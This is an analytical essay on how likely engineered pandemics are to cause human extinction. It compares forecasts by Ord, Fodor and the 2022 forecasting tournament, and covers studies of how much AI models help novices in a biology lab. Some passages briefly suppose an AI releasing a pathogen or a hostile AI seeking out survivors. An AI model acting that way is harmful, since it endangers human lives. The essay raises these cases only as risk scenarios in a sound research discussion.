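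Nearly all of this evidence concerns the past or present. Byrnes objected that Ord's estimate covers the whole century, and that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than in 2023. Nobody can have empirical evidence about 2085. Vasco Grilo, who shared Thorstad's post on the forum, replied that vaccines and protective equipment will also improve. He suggested that researchers could check whether laboratory accidents have become more common as DNA sequencing has become cheaper, and extrapolate the trend. Byrnes's point greatly weakens the argument based on how difficult engineering a pandemic is today, but it does not support any particular number. The size of the risk depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from new technology, and neither Ord nor Thorstad settles that.

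Thorstad also claims that "most experts are deeply skeptical" of Ord's figure. A commenter, ClimateDoc, checked his sources and found two papers with seven authors in total, plus a panel of four experts that one of those authors had convened. One of the papers, by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, concludes that a bioterrorist attack would probably be crude and kill far fewer people than popular scenarios suggest. That conclusion concerns the most likely attack, whereas Ord's estimate depends on the worst one. JWS added that specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median of 1%, which is lower than Ord's figure but does not amount to deep scepticism. Grilo cautioned that about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, the movement that Ord helped to found.

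Thorstad answered that he considered the claim uncontroversial, and asked Peeter Laas, a gene technologist who had advised an EU member state for 13 years, to confirm it. Laas had already written that he could not see the risk approaching 1% unless governments and laboratories spread dangerous agents unnecessarily. He thought a lone attacker could never cause more than a regional incident. Jeff Kaufman replied that this overlooks contagion. Laas's view is useful, but he is one specialist, and the search for surveys of biosecurity experts described in the 2026 forum post found only three. Thorstad may be right about what most experts think, but he has not provided enough evidence to show it.

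### Who has to prove what

Thorstad's general principle is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. How extraordinary a claim is depends on the prior, the probability a person gives it before looking at the evidence. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Someone who starts with a one in a million chance of catastrophe needs evidence with a strength of about 34,000 to reach 1 in 30, compared with only 3.4 for someone who starts at 1 in 100.

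Thorstad defends a low starting point by observing that most events have a tiny chance of causing existential catastrophe, perhaps 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. But a hundred years of rapid progress in biotechnology is not a typical event. Anyone confident that the risk over that period is below one in a million is also making a strong claim about technology that does not exist yet.

A commenter, calebp, complained that Thorstad had called Ord's number too high without giving his own. JoshuaBlake replied that Thorstad's demand for detailed arguments amounted to a low prior, and calebp partly withdrew the criticism but still wanted to see a prior, the updates from it and a final estimate. Thorstad shows that Ord's published arguments do not lead to 1 in 30, though Ord never claimed that they did. The request is still reasonable, because showing that 1 in 30 is an exaggeration requires an argument for a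 lower figure, and Part 13 does not contain one.

### Fodor's five conditions

James Fodor offered a lower figure in a 2020 critique of *The Precipice*. He split the path to extinction into five conditions and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had been met. The right-hand column of the table is an invented alternative that shows how sensitive the result is.

| Condition | Fodor | Alternative |
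|---|---|---|
| A pathogen that could cause extinction is possible | 1% | 10% |
| Technology can produce it within a century | 10% | 50% |
| Someone makes and releases it | 20% | 20% |
| Public health responses fail in all major countries | 10% | 50% |
| Medical responses come too late | 10% | 50% |
| All five | 0.0002% | 0.25% |

Fodor's probabilities multiply to two in a million, nearly 17,000 times lower than Ord's estimate. He warned readers not to take the numbers very seriously and presented them mainly to show where he disagreed with Ord. One of his reasons is that when more people can use a technique, more people can also use it to prevent and cure disease, which Ord underplays when he discusses wider access.

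The 1% drew the strongest objection. A commenter with a background in biosecurity agreed that causing extinction with a pandemic would be extremely hard today, but found it odd to call such a pathogen very likely impossible. Pathogens that evolution would not produce may still be physically possible, and the commenter expected biologists to get much better at exploring the possibilities over a hundred years. Fodor had also argued that no state would want an indiscriminate weapon. A deterrent works only if enemies know about it, and proving that a pathogen exists could reveal enough for them to prepare a defence. The commenter replied that states have spent heavily on biological weapons meant to spread widely among civilians, whether or not this was rational.

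Another reply was that Fodor estimated extinction while Ord estimated existential catastrophe. Fodor took 7,000 people as the smallest population that could recover, so his total leaves out any collapse with more survivors than that. How much this matters depends on the chance of recovery. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that some people put that chance at 99.9% and others at 10%, and he did not take a side. The commenter who raised the point thought it explained only a small part of the gap between the two estimates, because Ord seemed fairly optimistic about recovery.

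The last two conditions also seem to be linked. A pathogen that has spread despite public health measures in every major country is probably unusually hard to stop, so a 90% chance that medicine will stop it in time looks optimistic. Small changes to each step also multiply, so the total in the alternative column is 1,250 times Fodor's, even though no number in that column is above 50%. His method still has an advantage over Ord's, since a reader can see which step to dispute.

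### What people will not publish

Nobody may be willing to publish the strongest case for a high estimate, because a convincing account of how a pathogen could end humanity would be an extreme example of an information hazard, which is true information whose spread could help someone do harm. Ord told Wiblin that he had held back "quite a lot" in the book.

Thorstad writes that he has had a hard time getting effective altruists to tell him what the threat is supposed to be, so he began with the reasons for doubt. If he asks them how an attacker would get round the obstacles, a responsible person who knows the answer will stay silent, and so will a person who has no answer. He can therefore infer very little from silence. The published debate also leans towards low estimates, because the reasons for doubt are usually safer to publish.

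Because their best evidence is secret, those who believe the risk is high can't use it to persuade anyone, and outsiders can't correct their mistakes. Ord accepts that people should not simply trust those who say they have seen something frightening. A rumour of secret evidence can also spread until many people believe it, though few have checked it.

Even arguments that the risk is low can be hazardous. Some readers of Fodor's critique were uneasy that it listed obstacles to causing extinction and ways around them, and one hoped he had shown it to a biosecurity specialist before publishing. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the XPT's organisers, also as a precaution, kept questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament. They asked them only in surveys before and after it, with no written reasons for the forecasts.

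## The 2022 forecasting tournament and the comparison with AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022 to collect forecasts of threats to humanity and to see whether forecasters who disagreed could persuade each other. Of the 169 people it recruited, 89 were superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments, and 80 were experts on various risks. The organisers classed 14 of the 80 as experts on biological risk.

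Participants made their own forecasts and wrote down their reasons, then debated in teams and forecast again. The organisers asked about pathogens causing extinction or killing at least 10% of humanity only in the surveys before and after this process, so readers can see the arguments behind the forecasts only for smaller disasters.

### The step from catastrophe to extinction

The table gives the final medians for engineered pathogens, from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

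| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of humanity dies within five years | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 0.8% | 3% | 3.75 |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

The two groups' estimates are fairly close for the two smaller disasters but differ a hundredfold for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its figure for a 10% death toll implies that superforecasters gave such a catastrophe a 1 in 80 chance of ending in extinction, while the experts gave it 1 in 3. The hundredfold gap is therefore the product of a 3.75-fold disagreement about the chance of a catastrophe and a 27-fold disagreement about the chance that it ends in extinction. As with the 2008 survey, these ratios are only indicative because they are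 calculated from medians.

One in three is high even compared with other high estimates. The 2008 medians implied a one in five chance of extinction if a pandemic killed a billion people, slightly more than a tenth of humanity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one in ten, even though the disaster they considered had already killed 5 billion. The experts may have had good reasons for expecting worse, but the precaution against information hazards prevents anyone outside the group from checking them.

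Both groups thought a catastrophe caused by a natural pathogen was much less likely to end in extinction than one caused by an engineered pathogen. Superforecasters put the probability of a natural catastrophe at 1% and of extinction at 0.0018%, or about 1 extinction in 560 catastrophes. The experts gave 0.85% and 0.01%, or 1 in 85. Both groups evidently thought that deliberate design makes a pandemic harder to survive, which was also Ord's main reason for treating engineered pandemics separately.

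The experts thought extinction more likely than the superforecasters did, but they did not expect more of the large attacks that might lead to it. For biological attacks that kill at least 100,000 people by 2050, the experts' median forecast was zero, while the superforecasters expected about 0.19. The experts did expect more attacks with at least 1,000 deaths (3.4 against 2), but slightly fewer laboratory escapes that kill more than 1,000 people (0.5 against 0.68). These figures do not directly contradict the experts' 1% estimate of extinction risk, because the questions stop at 2050 and few experts answered some of them. The organisers suggest that one or both groups failed to connect their overall estimates with their estimates of particular routes. They also suggest that the experts had in mind a route the questions missed, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

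The arguments about smaller disasters largely match those between Ord and his critics, including the dispute over whether a state would want a weapon it could not target. Most teams thought technology would let more people make or alter pathogens, but they disagreed about how hard it would be to make one both deadly and contagious enough, and about whether anyone would use it successfully.

### Seven experts

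The 14 biorisk experts included eight graduate students, four policy researchers and two medical doctors. Six specialised in health security and one in synthetic biology. Only seven of the 14 completed the final survey, compared with 73 of 89 superforecasters. The experts' median of 1% is the fourth-lowest of their seven answers, so it is in effect one person's answer.

The organisers had recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and they warn against treating the group as representative of biorisk experts. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suspected that the experts were also unusually open to unorthodox ideas, such as human extinction this century, because few experts would volunteer for months of forecasting, whereas superforecasters already spend their spare time on tournaments. The commenter proposed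 personality tests to check this. The 1% estimate shows what a few specialists interested in existential risk believed, and is weak evidence of what the wider field believes.

The dropouts also make it hard to tell whether anyone changed their mind. The experts' median for extinction from engineered pathogens rose slightly between the two surveys, but half the experts had left by the second. The superforecasters' median fell about tenfold. Far fewer of them dropped out, so that fall is more likely to reflect a change of opinion, although the Forecasting Research Institute found that few participants changed their minds in the tournament as a whole.

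The answer format may also have affected the tournament's estimates. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") put extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The commenter who raised the problem agreed, but pointed out that even a thousandfold effect would matter greatly. People have the least practice estimating small probabilities such as 0.01%.

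### The accuracy check

Three years later, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts and finds that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, which is a reason to trust the superforecasters' medians more than a median of seven forecasts.

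Both superforecasters and experts underestimated progress in AI. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The largest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. The experts on these questions were AI specialists, so their better results are not evidence that the biorisk experts were accurate. The underestimates do suggest that any part of the biological risk estimates that depended on AI assumed slower progress than has occurred.

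The institute found no meaningful correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and views on long-range risk. The superforecasters' record is therefore no reason to prefer their 0.01% to the experts' 1%. Waiting will not settle the matter either. Someone who believes the 0.01% expects humanity to escape extinction by engineered pathogens with a probability of 99.99%, and someone who believes the 1% expects it with a probability of 99%. If humanity does escape until 2100, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by

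0.9999 / 0.99 ≈ 1.01

which is almost no evidence at all. Only arguments, or forecasts of events that would come well before extinction, could separate the two.

### Pandemics and AI compared

Each of the main sources that estimates both risks puts AI above engineered pandemics. The tournament's full report supplies the AI experts' figure.

| Source | Outcome | Engineered pandemic | AI | AI divided by pandemic |
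|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | Extinction before 2100 | 2% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe within a hundred years | 1 in 30 | 1 in 10 | 3 |
| XPT, experts on each risk | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| XPT, superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 0.38% | 38 |

Three of the four estimates put the risk from AI at about three times the risk from pandemics. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ord worked at the institute that ran the 2008 survey and the tournament recruited partly from the same intellectual circles. The XPT experts' ratio also compares different people, since biorisk experts gave the 1% and AI experts the 3%. If specialists tend to overrate the danger they study, the error cancels out of the ratio only if both groups overrate by the same factor, which is not guaranteed.

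The superforecasters answered both questions themselves, and they put the risk of extinction from AI at 38 times the risk from engineered pathogens. Their ratio for smaller catastrophes was much closer to that of the other groups. They gave AI a 2.13% chance of killing at least 10% of humanity, about 2.7 times their 0.8% for engineered pathogens, while AI experts gave 12%, four times the biorisk experts' 3%. By these medians, superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe had about an 18% chance of ending in extinction, compared with little more than 1% for a pandemic. A possible reason is that a disease has to reach survivors by spreading, whereas a hostile AI could look for them. The superforecasters differed from the others mostly in their confidence that some people would outlive a pandemic.

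The order of the other risks is less settled. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, every group rated biological risk below both AI and nuclear war. The superforecasters did, putting extinction through nuclear war at 0.074%, seven times their figure for engineered pathogens. But the specialists' median estimates for extinction were higher for engineered pathogens (1%) than for nuclear war (0.55%). Ord's estimates differ in the same direction by much more, with the risk from nuclear war at a thirtieth of the risk from engineered pandemics.

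Participants in the tournament who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Some of the disagreement about pandemics may therefore have little to do with biology. People seem to differ in how fragile they think civilisation is, or in how readily they accept arguments for unprecedented disasters, and these differences would raise or lower all their estimates together.

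### Counting one catastrophe twice

The table lists AI and engineered pandemics as separate risks, but one event could belong to both. A person might use AI to make a pathogen, or an AI might cause a pandemic on its own. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that almost every AI leader its reporters ask in private names a killer pathogen as the AI risk that worries them most. A respondent with this fear could reasonably count it under AI, pandemics, or both.

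If the same event counts under both headings, adding the two figures makes the total too high. The correct sum is

chance of either = chance from AI + chance from pandemics − chance of an event that counts as both

Ord's estimates of 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics add up to 13.3% if they don't overlap. If half of the pandemic risk also counted as AI risk, the total would be 11.7%, and if all of it did, 10%. The total would fall by a quarter at most, but the pandemic risk unrelated to AI would fall from 3.3% to 1.7% in the first case and to zero in the second. Someone could also leave out AI-assisted pandemics altogether, by counting them as AI risk when asked about pathogens and as pathogen risk when asked about AI.

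Estimates of AI risk often include harms other than AI acting against its makers. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* puts the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe related to advanced AI at 11.7%. Humans losing control of AI accounts for 5.7 percentage points of that, and all other routes account for 6.0, which would include a pandemic that a person caused with AI's help. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts that gives a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm that could kill millions. That figure combines a capability with an outcome and covers several kinds of weapon, so it cannot be compared with an estimate of biological risk.

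A cleaner method is to ask the same people for the total risk and for AI's part in it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes doing this with a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. The median share of the risk assigned to AI was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. Some experts argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others considered the non-AI routes substantial risks in their own right. This method removes the arithmetic error, but each expert still has to decide whether a pandemic made with AI's help counts as caused by AI.

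With no assumption about the pace of progress, the same panel gave 10% for any cause and 5% for AI. That leaves roughly five points for everything else, including nuclear war and every pandemic that AI did not cause. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts by four leading AI models, which were higher. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports them as 19% for any cause and 12.3% for AI. Two months earlier, the best model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test. That is a reason to take the models' forecasts seriously, but, as with the XPT's accuracy check, skill at questions that resolve soon is weak evidence of skill at forecasting to 2100. The models were also presumably trained on many of the human estimates, so their forecasts are not fully independent.

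### How AI has changed the biological forecasts

Since 2022 researchers have asked more often about smaller epidemics, which are easier to reason about and safer to discuss. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched top virologists. Because 100,000 deaths is about one in 80,000 people alive, none of these figures is an estimate of extinction risk.

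The experts also thought safeguards could undo most of the increase. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, their median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Most participants had expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, years later than it did.

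*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar result by modelling a world in which AI lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make pathogens as complex as influenza and helps them plan attacks. In the model, the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added probability of 0.85% gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, or less than 0.02% of humanity. Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates, though with high uncertainty.

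Both estimates depend on how much AI helps people do practical work, which an AI model's good test scores do not establish. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this help directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a demanding series of tasks on their own. A random half could use leading AI models from mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off, and the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

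The trial had nine successes, too few to detect a moderate effect. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, and people with AI tended to get further before they stopped. The trial is good evidence against those models having a very large effect on novices. It did not test trained biologists, whom AI might help more.

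Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. The median prediction was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. After learning the outcome, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their forecast of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 left it alone. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. (They counted an outbreak as major if it caused at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage.)

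AI had already matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test when these forecasters gave their starting figure of 0.3%. The experts in the earlier survey had said that this would raise the risk to 1.5%. The two groups were different, so their estimates do not necessarily conflict, but the later group evidently did not treat the test as a reason for a fivefold increase. Its members also differed at least 200-fold among themselves, with a quarter putting the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more.

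They did expect a different trial result to change their forecast. If a repeat with newer models found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median would be 0.7%. If half of the people with AI succeeded, it would be 1.3%. They thought such results were unlikely soon, and predicted that 7% would succeed with AI in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

Those predictions may be too low. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the conversations and notebooks from the trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 participants with AI as successful at one planning stage, but only 29 of them went on to use a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 completed the task. Lack of manual skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than the headline result suggested.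 The 12 may have been more capable than the rest, so better advice would not necessarily have brought everyone up to the same success rate. But the 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues tested no longer made the consequential mistakes, and they handled badly written questions better. The fall from 0.3% to 0.2% was a response to the performance of models that are now well out of date.

It is unclear how much any of this should change estimates of extinction risk. If extinction risk rose in proportion to the risk of ordinary epidemics, a fivefold increase would raise the superforecasters' estimate from 0.01% to 0.05% and the biorisk experts' from 1% to 5%. But the two need not rise together. Helping novices mostly increases the number of people who can copy what specialists already do, and known pathogens are very unlikely to kill everyone. An AI that helped skilled people create something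 worse than any known disease could raise extinction risk a great deal while barely changing the number of epidemics, and a trial with novices would not detect this effect.
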